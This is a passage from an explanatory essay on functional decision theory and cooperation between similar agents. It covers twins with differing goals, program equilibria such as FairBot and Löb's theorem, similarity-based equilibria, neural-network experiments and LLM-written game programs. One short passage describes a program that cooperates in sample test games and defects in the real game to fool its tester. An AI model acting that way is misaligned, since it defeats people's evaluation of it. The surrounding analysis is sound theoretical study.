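Both patterns are in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence for its mechanism is weaker than the table suggests. The two prisoner's dilemmas differ only in the payoff for mutual defection, 4 in one and 12 in the other. Almost any theory would predict more defection when its payoff is higher, even if players ignored similarity. The players rated each other after choosing, so some may have cooperated for other reasons and then judged their partner to be like them. Fischer and Savranevski didn't manipulate the ratings, and in the prisoner's dilemma the difference between the low and high raters was barely statistically significant ($p$ = 0.048).

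Another experiment, on tacit coordination, suggests that people aren't only being nicer to those who resemble them. Players learned whether their partner identified with the same descriptive words as they did, then chose between a safe payoff and a risky one. Similarity made them take the risk more often in games where both had to make the same choice to win, and less often in games where they had to make different choices. We would expect this if they were using similarity to predict what their partner would do.

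It is unclear how accurate those predictions are. In the 2023 experiment, the only objective sign of similarity was the number of matching answers to the six visible puzzles, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.37. The results compare the ratings with cooperation, but don't show whether partners who rated each other as similar chose alike more often. Artificial agents might rely on a measurement of similarity instead of ratings. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study how similarity could support cooperation between such agents in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*.

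FDT needs a different number from $p_s$, even when $p_s$ is accurate. Fischer and Savranevski suggest that in repeated games a player can estimate $p_s$ from the share of past rounds in which both players made the same choice. By that count, the two strangers who each cooperate 95% of the time are very similar, and both would cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma with the higher threshold, although neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. Two students from the same town may likewise match because they learned the same manners as children. An EDT agent would count that towards $w$ if her own choice was evidence of those manners, while an FDT agent would count it only if the manners were part of how both students reasoned about the game.

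## A twin with different preferences

Two agents can reason in exactly the same way and still want different things. Suppose that one agent wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants as many staples as possible. They work in separate workshops and cannot communicate. Each has enough wire for one item of the kind it wants or, because of the tools it happens to own, three of the kind the other wants. Making the other's good counts as cooperating. The table gives the number of paperclips that result, which is all the paperclip agent cares about:

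| | Staple agent makes paperclips | Staple agent makes staples |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent makes staples | 3 | 0 |
| Paperclip agent makes paperclips | 4 | 1 |

The staple agent's payoffs are the same, counted in staples, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating is worth $3P_C$ paperclips to the paperclip agent, and defecting is worth $3P_D + 1$. Since the degree of dependence $w$ is $P_C - P_D$, she should cooperate if

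$$3w > 1$$

or whenever $w$ is above 1/3. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), derives the general rule. If an agent can make $b_u$ units of her own good or $b_{other}$ of the other's, and the other agent is in the same position, she should cooperate when $b_{other}$ is greater than $b_u / w$. In his example, each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, so $w$ is 0.6 and the other's good must be at least 5/3 times as easy to make. Here it is three times as easy.

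Cooperating in this game has nothing to do with kindness. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, makes the same point with a paperclip-making opponent that feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips or pain at losing them, so a human player has no reason to care how it fares.

### Goals inside the label

Under the strict reading of FDT, $w$ is zero here. The label on an agent's variable includes her probability distribution $P$, and $P$ covers $V$, the utility of the outcome. $V$ counts paperclips for one agent and staples for the other, so the labels differ, and setting one variable does not change the other. Both agents defect and end up with one item each, when they could have had three.

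We can describe this as two functions or as one function with two different inputs, but the formula gives the same result either way. If one calculator is adding 6288 and 1048 and another is adding 6288 and 1049, supposing that the first sum had a different result doesn't tell us what to suppose about the second.

A critic in a forum discussion of FDT makes this objection in general terms. When two FDT agents with different utility functions and different knowledge play a prisoner's dilemma, their decisions are two logical variables. A defender of FDT can assume that the variables are similar enough to change together, but she could just as easily assume that they aren't, and then the CDT analysis applies. The critic thinks FDT's account of these suppositions is too vague to decide between the two. He adds that the published papers carefully claim cooperation only between identical copies,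 although some researchers seem to believe the stronger claim and much of the public has picked it up from them. He is nearly right about the papers, but Levinstein and Soares go a little further by letting the twin run a close approximation of the agent's algorithm.

Ordinary twins already want different things. Each cares only about her own payoff, so one wants money in the first account and the other wants money in the second. On this description, they have different utility functions, and even an exact copy fails the strict test. If we describe both goals as "money in my account", they have the same utility function. Oesterheld treats wanting money in different accounts as a difference in goals, and compares agents with different values to players who are each trying to increase a different bank balance. Yudkowsky and Soares must have the second description in mind, because they count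 the twins as computing the same function. But if "my account" can refer to two accounts, it isn't obvious why "the good I want" can't refer to paperclips and staples.

### A shared rule with goals as its input

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as a method for "taking a set of beliefs and goals and selecting an action". This suggests a simple repair. We could give the method a single node, with the agent's goals as one of its inputs, and let her suppose that the whole method were different.

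She then has to decide what to suppose about its output for goals other than her own. If each agent may choose freely, the paperclip agent will pick the rule "make paperclips, whatever you want", which gives her four, and the staple agent will pick "make staples, whatever you want". These rules differ, so neither agent controls the other, and both defect.

Oesterheld discusses a player called Dennis who tries something similar. Dennis reasons that if he can settle what is rational for everyone, he should settle on "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Oesterheld replies that Dennis's reasons for this rule don't matter to the other players, but each of them has a similar reason of her own. By adopting the rule, Dennis only makes it more likely that another player, Dana, will decide that everyone should cooperate except Dana.

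So an agent can suppose only that the other will adopt a rule like hers, with his goals in place of hers, not one that favours her by name. The repair works if we add that restriction, but it then depends mostly on the restriction, which doesn't follow from treating goals as an input.

### Choosing for both roles

The agents could choose a policy for both roles, rather than a single act, before taking into account which role is theirs. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that most prisoner's dilemmas are at least slightly asymmetric, because players rarely value the outcomes in exactly the same way. Kollin suggests that two ideal FDT agents could still cooperate by adopting the policy "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". The game of choosing such a policy is symmetric even when the original game isn't. He compares this to the work of the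 philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who both asked what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society.

For the two workshops there are four policies:

| Policy | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other's good | 3 | 3 |
| Each makes its own good | 1 | 1 |
| Both make paperclips | 4 | 0 |
| Both make staples | 0 | 4 |

If an agent is equally likely to end up in either role, and values a staple in one role as much as a paperclip in the other, she should choose the first policy. If a staple is instead worth $\lambda$ paperclips, the first policy is worth $3 + 3\lambda$, and having both agents make staples is worth $4\lambda$, which is more if $\lambda$ is above 3. When $\lambda$ is 10, for example, the totals are 33 and 40, so the paperclip agent should give up all her paperclips. If $\lambda$ is below 1/3, both should make paperclips.

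The agents' preferences don't determine $\lambda$. Multiplying an agent's utility function by ten doesn't change any of her choices, so we can't use her choices to decide which version to add to another agent's. The forum critic makes this complaint too. He thinks FDT can recommend cooperating in asymmetric games only through a veil-of-ignorance argument, which would make all FDT agents altruistic towards one another and would depend on a scale that utility functions don't have.

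One common answer to this problem is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, but Oesterheld objects that this can leave some players worse off than they would be without a compromise. If a beggar and a millionaire weight their preferences equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone equal gains. In the workshops, the first policy gives each agent two more items than if neither cooperated, while the last two leave one agent with nothing. Equal gains still require some comparison between agents, but he argues that a mistake in that comparison would matter less because everyone would still gain something.

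A harder problem is that the paperclip agent has never been unsure which agent she is. She wants paperclips and places no value on the staples she would have wanted in the other role. Kollin sees a version of this difficulty for agents who ignore which of them has more computing power. The proposal relies on them giving enough probability to a nearby course of events in which they play the other side, and he says it isn't obvious that they do. He also suspects that being updateless in this way is partly a matter of having certain preferences.

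The idea is much more convincing when the agents are unsure about the world and not about their goals. In an example of Oesterheld's, two agents will each get control of a cake machine tomorrow. The first gets 2 units of utility from a portion of strawberry cake and 1 from vanilla, and the second has the opposite tastes. They don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. Each will be able to send herself one portion, or send the other agent a portion 20% larger. If the two flavours are equally likely, an agent can expect:

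- 1.5 if both keep their cake.
- 1.8 if both always send it to the other.
- 2.2 if they agree to send all of it to whoever prefers the flavour. She then gets 2.2 portions worth 4.4 half the time, and nothing otherwise.

Each should therefore want to commit to the last policy today, although whoever dislikes tomorrow's flavour will regret it. Neither has to imagine having preferences she doesn't have. The paperclip and staple agents could reason this way only if they had made their agreement before anyone decided what they would want.

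### Matching acts by their place in the game

We can avoid the imaginary role by describing the options differently. If we call one option "make one of what I want" and the other "make three of what the other agent wants", both agents face the same problem, described in the same words. The intuition behind this, which Gloor (2017) summarises in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, is that deterministic reasoners who follow the same algorithm in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions.

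For the workshops, we can make a stronger claim than "unlikely". Suppose the agents run the same program, which uses the words "paperclip" and "staple" only as names. Swapping the names throughout the input then swaps them in the output and changes nothing else. So the staple agent is like the twin whose programming language exchanges capital and small letters, and $w$ is 1 even in the intervention version of FDT. If the program broke ties alphabetically, the match would fail only for ties.

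The match depends on the payoffs being symmetric. Suppose the staple agent has worse tools and can make only 1.5 paperclips. If he cooperates, the paperclip agent gains 1.5, so she should cooperate only if $w$ is above 2/3, while his threshold is still 1/3. If both started with a $w$ of 0.5, he would cooperate and she would defect, leaving her with 2.5 paperclips and him with no staples. He can foresee this, so he has no reason to cooperate either. Yet both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives her 1.5 paperclips and him 3 staples, to mutual defection, which gives each 1. *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* similarly argues that knowing one's opponent is capable of this kind of reasoning isn't enough to decide whether to cooperate.

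In some games, the players don't face matching choices. The forum critic asks what FDT recommends in the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Only one player moves first, and every later turn has a different pot. We could treat "pass" on one turn as the counterpart of "pass" on the next, but the players would need some reason beyond the payoffs to do so.

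*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, says that asymmetries do not break this sort of cooperation, "but they make it messy". That seems fair when $w$ is well above both players' thresholds. When $w$ lies between the thresholds, the players need to settle on a compromise first, which again requires choosing weights.

### Relying on correlation alone

Oesterheld's rule requires only that the agent's cooperation makes the other's more likely, not that the two share a function. He wants his argument to work under any decision theory that counts more than the causal effects of an act. He illustrates the rule with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. A player who replies "C" gives each of the others $2, and one who replies "D" gives herself $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and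 $5 if all defect. If a player's cooperation raises each other player's probability of cooperating by $w$, she should cooperate when $38w$ is more than 5, which means $w$ above about 13%.

This helps the paperclip agent only if agents with different goals are correlated. Oesterheld argues that they can be, because a decision theory tells an agent how to pursue her goals, not which goals to have. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, though their values differ a good deal. This shows that agents with different goals can have similar decision theories, but not how large $w$ is between two agents who share only a decision theory.

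One might object that an agent is correlated only with near-copies of herself, who would mostly share her goals and so have little to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld is sceptical of this, but concedes that it is hard to be sure without an agreed formal theory. His own proposal can work even if $w$ is tiny because it concerns agents across an enormous universe. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more to do so. The paperclip agent has only one opponent, so if $w$ is 1%, she should cooperate only if each of them could make more than a hundred units of the other's good for every unit of their own they gave up. Oesterheld doubts that correlations between people on Earth are usually strong enough for his argument.

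The size of $w$ also depends on why the agent cooperates. According to Oesterheld, acting only for a certain reason gives no information about agents who don't care about that reason. The paperclip agent learns nothing about the other workshop if she makes staples because her paperclip machine is broken. But if she makes them because of an argument about similar reasoners, she learns something about anyone who would take that argument seriously, whatever their preferences. She should defect in Hofstadter's game if the 19 other players dismiss the argument.

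Her choice also depends on what she knows about the others. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells each of them, reliably, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player's own choice then gives her almost no new evidence about the others, so she defects, as does nearly everyone else who hears the same thing. He proposes committing to cooperate before hearing any predictions. An agent who relies on correlation therefore needs to choose her policy early, even if she doesn't have to imagine being someone else.

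The remaining weakness, as with the brothers who share a gene, is that a bare correlation can bypass both agents' reasoning. Oesterheld distinguishes the cases by saying that genes cause decisions, whereas logic connects similar reasoners: if one agent cooperates, every other implementation of her algorithm cooperates too. This is true of exact implementations, but he applies it to agents with different goals, who may not be implementing the same algorithm. The conditional version of FDT doesn't require a shared algorithm, but the intervention version requires some shared part to intervene on. A natural candidate is the step at which both agents ask whether the other's similarity is a reason to cooperate. Their goals enter only afterwards, when each compares the gain with the cost. If both carry out that step in the same way, one node can represent it, with arrows to both acts.

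### A twin who dislikes cooperating

The difference in goals may also be slight. In the original twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the twin dislikes trusting people, so that cooperating is as bad for him as losing an extra $5,000. Otherwise he is an exact copy. Cooperating is now worth $1,000,000P_C - 5,000$ dollars to him, and defecting is still worth $1,000,000P_D + 1,000$. He should cooperate if

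$$1{,}000{,}000\,w > 6{,}000$$

or whenever $w$ is above 0.006. The agent's own threshold is still 0.001. The two would act differently only if $w$ were between these values. If they arrive at the same estimate of $w$, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it falls in that gap one time in 200.

On the strict reading, though, the twin's $V$ is different, so his variable has a different label and $w$ is zero. Both defect, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A dislike worth a single dollar would have the same effect. This is a good reason not to require the whole function to be identical, because that standard makes the advice depend on a difference that neither agent's reasoning is sensitive to. If $w$ is really 0.9, the twin's dislike would have to be worth $899,000 before he should defect.

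The agent needs to know roughly how strong the dislike is. If the dislike were worth $2,000,000, the twin would defect even if he were certain she would do whatever he did, so she should defect too.

### Opposed interests

Preferences matter much more when one agent's gain is the other's loss. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples. They rule separate universes, use the same decision algorithm, and have a hundred tons of steel each. Here each can make either good equally well, so the queen makes one fewer paperclip for every staple she makes. Even if she were certain that the king would do whatever she does, she would gain nothing by cooperating. In the workshops, cooperation was worthwhile because of the threefold difference in productivity, and the dependence between the agents' choices only allowed them to get that benefit.

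Even that difference may not be enough if the agents dislike each other's goods. Suppose each regards one item of the other's kind as being as bad as losing $c$ of its own. The paperclip agent's payoffs are now:

- 4 if she defects and the other cooperates, since there are no staples.
- $3 - 3c$ if both cooperate.
- $1 - c$ if both defect.
- $-4c$ if she cooperates and the other defects.

Comparing the two acts as before, she should cooperate if

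$$w > \frac{1 + 3c}{3 + c}$$

When $c$ is 0, this is the old threshold of 1/3. It rises to about 0.71 when $c$ is 0.5, and to 1 when $c$ is 1, where the game is zero-sum and even perfect dependence gives her no reason to cooperate. When $c$ is negative, each agent values the other's good, and the threshold falls to zero when a staple is worth a third of a paperclip to her. She should then make staples even if she follows CDT.

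In some games with opposed interests, it is unclear which acts count as matching. Suppose each agent shows one side of a coin. The first wins if the two sides are the same, and the second wins if they differ. Swapping the names of heads and tails throughout leaves every payoff unchanged, so the two sides have the same place in the game. Matching acts by their place therefore gives no reason to pair the first agent's heads with the second's heads rather than his tails. The pairing also decides the winner, since the first agent wins if their programs always return the same side and the second wins if they always return opposite sides. Neither can improve the result by supposing that the shared program returned something else, and the loser would do better to toss the coin.

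## Programs that can read or compare one another

In the cases so far, each agent has had to infer how the other player's reasoning is connected with hers. In a program game, each player instead submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input, and the two programs then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for the players. In a 2004 paper, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

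The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard described it in 1988, and Oesterheld and colleagues find it in a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee. Suppose Erin and Frank both submit this program, with the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets $1,000,000. If Erin submits anything else, Frank's program defects and she gets at most $1,000. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if each player picks a definite act in an equilibrium of any game, then programs that always perform those acts are also an equilibrium.

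Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls the copy-detecting program IsMeBot and points out that it is fragile. If Frank adds a comment line, which the computer skips when it runs the program, Erin's program finds a difference and defects. Frank's program also defects, because it compares her code with its own new text, and each player gets $1,000. The players could agree to strip out comments and spaces and standardise variable names before comparing, but since extensional identity is undecidable, no such clean-up will catch every harmless rewriting.

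### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes the need to compare programs. Its FairBot program searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also be used to reason about programs because we can encode any program as a number.

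FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. Because its proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. FairBot finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects. The proof for a program that always cooperates is short, so FairBot finds it and cooperates.

Each of two FairBots cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with their code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. According to Löb's theorem, if the system can prove $\Box X \to X$, where $\Box X$ means "there is a proof of $X$", then it can prove $X$. The system can therefore prove "if there is a proof of $X$, then $X$ is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because it seems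 that a sound system should be able to prove this for every statement.

Let $A$ be the statement that Erin's FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that Frank's does. Then:

1. By the way the programs work, $A$ is true exactly when $\Box B$ is, and $B$ is true exactly when $\Box A$ is. The system can prove this from the code.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "$A$ and $B$". It yields a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$.
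3. By step 1, $A$ and $B$ are then both true.
4. The system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it can prove $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "$A$ and $B$".
6. So there are proofs of $A$ and of $B$. Each FairBot finds the one it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. It still holds if Frank adds comments, renames every variable, or writes his FairBot in another programming language.

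Löb's theorem itself has a short proof. It uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself:

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to X)$$

Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can contain its own description. If there is a proof of $L$, then there is a proof of $\Box L \to X$, which is equivalent to $L$. There is also a proof of $\Box L$, because the system can describe the mechanical process of checking a proof. Combining the two gives a proof of $X$. So $\Box L$ implies $\Box X$, and since we assumed that $\Box X$ implies $X$, we know that $\Box L$ implies $X$. This is equivalent to $L$, so we have proved $L$. Therefore $\Box L$ is true, and $X$ follows.

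The outcome can depend on whether a program searches for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues compare DupocBot, a version of FairBot whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. A CupodBot facing its copy defects exactly when there is a proof that it does, so by Löb's theorem it defects, even though it sounds more generous than DupocBot. Two players who submit CupodBot get $1,000 each.

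Duclaux and colleagues explain this by a symmetry. The proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable names, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Exchanging them throughout two programs therefore exchanges what the programs do. This means a program and its exchanged version always play opposite acts against each other. DupocBot and CupodBot are such a pair. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it defects and gets $1,001,000, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. This result settled an open question, at least for their choice of proof system. The pair is also a natural example of a twin with crossed wires, because the two programs are the same up to a relabelling.

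FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up $1,000 for nothing. An FDT agent should not do this. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The always-cooperate program fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms than the first.

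### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as I have described it, can't run on a real computer, because its search never ends when there is no proof. A practical version has to give up after checking every proof of up to $k$ characters, so it can find a proof only if a short enough one exists. One might expect the two programs to defect, reasoning that Erin's would have to prove that Frank's finds a proof that Erin's finds a proof, and so on, and that no proof of $k$ characters could contain all of that.

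Critch showed that they cooperate anyway if $k$ is large enough. His version of Löb's theorem follows the same steps as the original but also tracks the length of each proof. The argument works because $k$ appears in the programs only as a number, which takes few digits to write. A FairBot that searches through proofs of up to a million characters is only three digits longer than one that stops at a thousand. A proof can describe such a search without carrying it out, so the proof the programs need grows much more slowly than $k$, and for large enough $k$ it falls within the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues rederived the result for a fully specified proof system and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

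This makes FairBot possible, but running it can take a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 characters, too many to search one by one. A player could help by sending the proof along with her code, because checking a proof is much quicker than finding it.

### Simulating the opponent

A program could run the opponent's code and copy the result instead of proving what the opponent will do. But if both programs do this, Erin's runs Frank's, which runs Erin's, and so on, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action.

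When two such programs meet, each level of the simulation has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the last. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the chain is 100 programs long on average, and it passes 1,000 only about once in 23,000 games. The last program ends the chain by cooperating, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on up the chain. So both players' programs cooperate every time.

An opponent who always defects can take some advantage of this. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, he gets $11,000 on average, which is more than the $1,000 that FairBot would leave him but far less than the $1,000,000 that he could have had by cooperating. In general, an opponent who cooperates with probability $c$ meets cooperation with probability

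$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,c$$

so he loses almost as much cooperation as he withholds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, his best reply is to cooperate every time as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most a third.

The simulating program also cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the simulating program, either outright or by copying FairBot. This is the premise that Löb's theorem needs, so such a proof exists. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) is about pairings of this kind. The two programs use different procedures, and their outputs also differ, since the simulating program cooperates 1% of the time against an opponent who always defects and FairBot never does. Players who can read each other's code therefore don't need to submit logically equivalent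 programs, only programs whose actions in this one game are connected in the right way.

### Seeing only a number

Players rarely have complete access to each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues add that full access allows a very large number of equilibria, many of them bad, and that it suits machine learning poorly, because at least one network would have to take as input a network at least as big as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* therefore lets each player see only one number, which measures how differently the two players make the present decision.

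In the games that Oesterheld and colleagues study, each player submits a policy, which is a rule for turning an observed number into an act or a probability for each act. A function called diff takes the two policies and gives each a number, possibly with some random noise. Each player then acts as their policy prescribes for that number. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player $G$ and defecting gives oneself 1. When $G$ is 3, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as they were for the paperclip and staple agents. The twin prisoner's dilemma, in thousands of dollars, is the same game with a $G$ of 1,000.

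The simplest useful policy has a threshold $\theta$. It cooperates if the observed difference is at most $\theta$ and defects if it is greater. If all policies have this form, the natural measure of how much two of them differ is the distance between their thresholds, so player $i$ observes

$$d_i = |\theta_1 - \theta_2| + Z_i$$

where $Z_i$ is noise, drawn separately for each player and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

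Suppose Frank's threshold is 1. If Erin's is also 1, each observes only the noise, which never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. The table gives the results of other choices when $G$ is 3.

| Erin's threshold | Erin cooperates | Frank cooperates | Erin's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 75% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
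| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

She does best by matching him. Lowering her threshold by 0.1 makes her test stricter by 0.1 and raises the difference she observes by 0.1, so she cooperates 20 percentage points less often. Frank's test hasn't changed, so he cooperates only 10 points less often. His cooperation falls half as much as hers, which means the degree of dependence $w$ is one half. Cooperating is worthwhile in this game when $Gw$ is at least 1, so she has no reason to lower her threshold if $G$ is at least 2.

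In their first result, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If the noise is evenly spread between 0 and some maximum and $G$ is at least 2, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are zero or below and both players always defect, or the thresholds are equal and lie anywhere between zero and the maximum. So players can get stuck at a low level of cooperation. For example, if both thresholds are 0.1 and the maximum is 1, both players cooperate 10% of the time and neither gains by changing alone.

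How often the players can cooperate in equilibrium depends on the shape of the noise, not its size. If the noise becomes ten times as large, the players can multiply their thresholds by ten, and everything else stays the same. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, there is no equilibrium in which both players always cooperate. When $G$ is 2 and the noise has a single peak, the equilibria are the pairs of equal thresholds at or below the peak. On a bell curve, half the noise lies above the peak, so in equilibrium the players cooperate at most half the time.

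#### Which outcomes a similarity score allows

The diff function determines how much cooperation is possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies can be an equilibrium under some diff function exactly when each player gets at least her minimax payoff, the most she can be sure of getting however the other player acts. Full access to code allows the same outcomes. A diff function that returns only 0 or 1 is enough to support any of them. We pick one policy for each player, let the function return 0 when both players submit the chosen policies and 1 otherwise, and have each policy punish the other player if it observes a 1.

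The theorem does not require the diff function to measure similarity in any ordinary sense. With $G$ equal to 2, for example, there is an equilibrium in which Erin always cooperates and Frank does so two thirds of the time, which gives her 4/3 and him 7/3. The diff function behind it gives 0 to these two different policies and 1 to two copies of Erin's, so it counts a copy of Erin's policy as more different from hers than Frank's is. The players would get the same result from a list of approved pairs.

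A second theorem adds conditions that a sensible measure should meet. The measure must treat the two players symmetrically, no policy may look more similar to a given policy than a copy of that policy does, and a player who wants to look different must be able to do so while still playing any strategy. The game must also be symmetric, and each act must give each player a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what the other does. The games with $G$ meet this last condition, but the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that isn't worse for them than another equilibrium. The proof's main idea is that a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy instead.

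Neither theorem supplies the measure of similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine that a mediator who wants the players to cooperate might provide it, or that the players might see that both policies came from the same code base.

#### Training networks to use the number

Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder version of the game to test whether learning systems could reach these equilibria. Each player is a neural network that receives the similarity number and a random list of numbers, then outputs another list. One complicated function defines full cooperation, and another defines full defection. The closer a network's outputs are to the first function's, the more it cooperates. With $G$ set to 5, each player gets –1 if both fully cooperate and –5 if both fully defect. The difference between two networks is the average distance between their outputs, plus noise.

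The two networks took turns learning, each adjusting its parameters to do better against the other's current version. When they started from random parameters, they ended in mutual defection. In all 26 runs at least one player's final payoff was below –5, and the average was –5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents helps when the opponent already does the same. The best reply to an opponent that ignores the number is to defect, so training never pushed either network to start cooperating this way.

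The researchers then tried training each network separately first, to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks. After this training, all 28 pairs of networks cooperated when the number was low and moved towards defection as it rose. They then learned against each other as before, and in 26 of 28 runs they settled on a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all the runs was –2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

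However, this result depended heavily on the preparation. The networks cooperated almost fully after it, then unlearned part of this when they trained against each other. They had also learned to tell copies from random networks, which is easier than telling a cooperative opponent from a trained one that would exploit them. The experiment shows that such equilibria exist in a complicated game and that learning can stay near one. It is much weaker evidence that networks would find one without such preparation.

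### What would happen if nobody could look

Players who are alike end up cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in these results, but this does not favor FDT over CDT, because a CDT agent would cooperate in a program game too. If Erin expects Frank to submit FairBot, she knows that his program will read hers and act on what it finds, so her choice of program causally affects what his program does. She submits a program that cooperates because this causes his to cooperate. The same is true when the players see only a similarity number, because her threshold affects the number he observes. Oesterheld and colleagues say they analyze the game from the position of the people who submit the policies in order to avoid the philosophical dispute about how a copy should choose.

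Once the programs are running, neither one's act causes the other's, and Löb's theorem connects the two acts by logic alone. This is a good example of a precise logical dependence between programs with different code. But the dependence exists because each program takes the other's code as input and looks for facts about it. The twins in the original dilemma sit in separate rooms. A FairBot in one of those rooms can only defect, because it has no code to search for a proof about.

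Duclaux and colleagues analyze the cases between these extremes. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent might have submitted. If the distribution always assigns probability 1 to the actual opponent, the players can read each other's code. If it is the same whatever the opponent submits, they learn nothing. One can adapt FairBot to this model by having it cooperate if the total probability of opponents that provably cooperate is high enough. The adapted program is no longer safe, because the actual opponent may be one that does not provably cooperate.

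A player has undetectable deviations if she can always swap her program for one that looks the same to her opponent and does whatever she likes. If both players have them, the program game has exactly the same outcomes as the original game in equilibria without randomising. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. Suppose Frank can only test Erin's program on a list of sample games. If she can tell the real game from the samples, she can submit a program that cooperates in all the samples and defects in the real game, so his tests give her no reason to cooperate. A designer could exploit a predictor in the same way by installing a program that counts the games.

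Twins in separate rooms can't detect each other's deviations, so this theorem implies that they defect. This isn't evidence against FDT, because the definition of an equilibrium uses the CDT idea of a best response, which Soares criticizes. So we can't use the theory of program games to decide whether copies who don't see each other should cooperate.

### Language models as authors and players

Until recently, almost everything in this field was theory about programs that people had written by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used language models instead. It first tested whether models can understand such programs, using 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini,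 was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every name with random characters, so the models weren't relying much on labels. They did worse on strategies that involve chance.

In another experiment, two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without consulting each other. The programs could search each other's text for patterns and keywords, and then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, 85.5% of their moves were cooperative, and after a round of mutual cooperation a program cooperated again in 305 cases out of 306. Programs that checked for identical text would almost certainly have defected throughout, so this is some evidence that models can write tests that tolerate differences. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling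 back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round without reading any code. The experiment had no single-round version to separate the two explanations.

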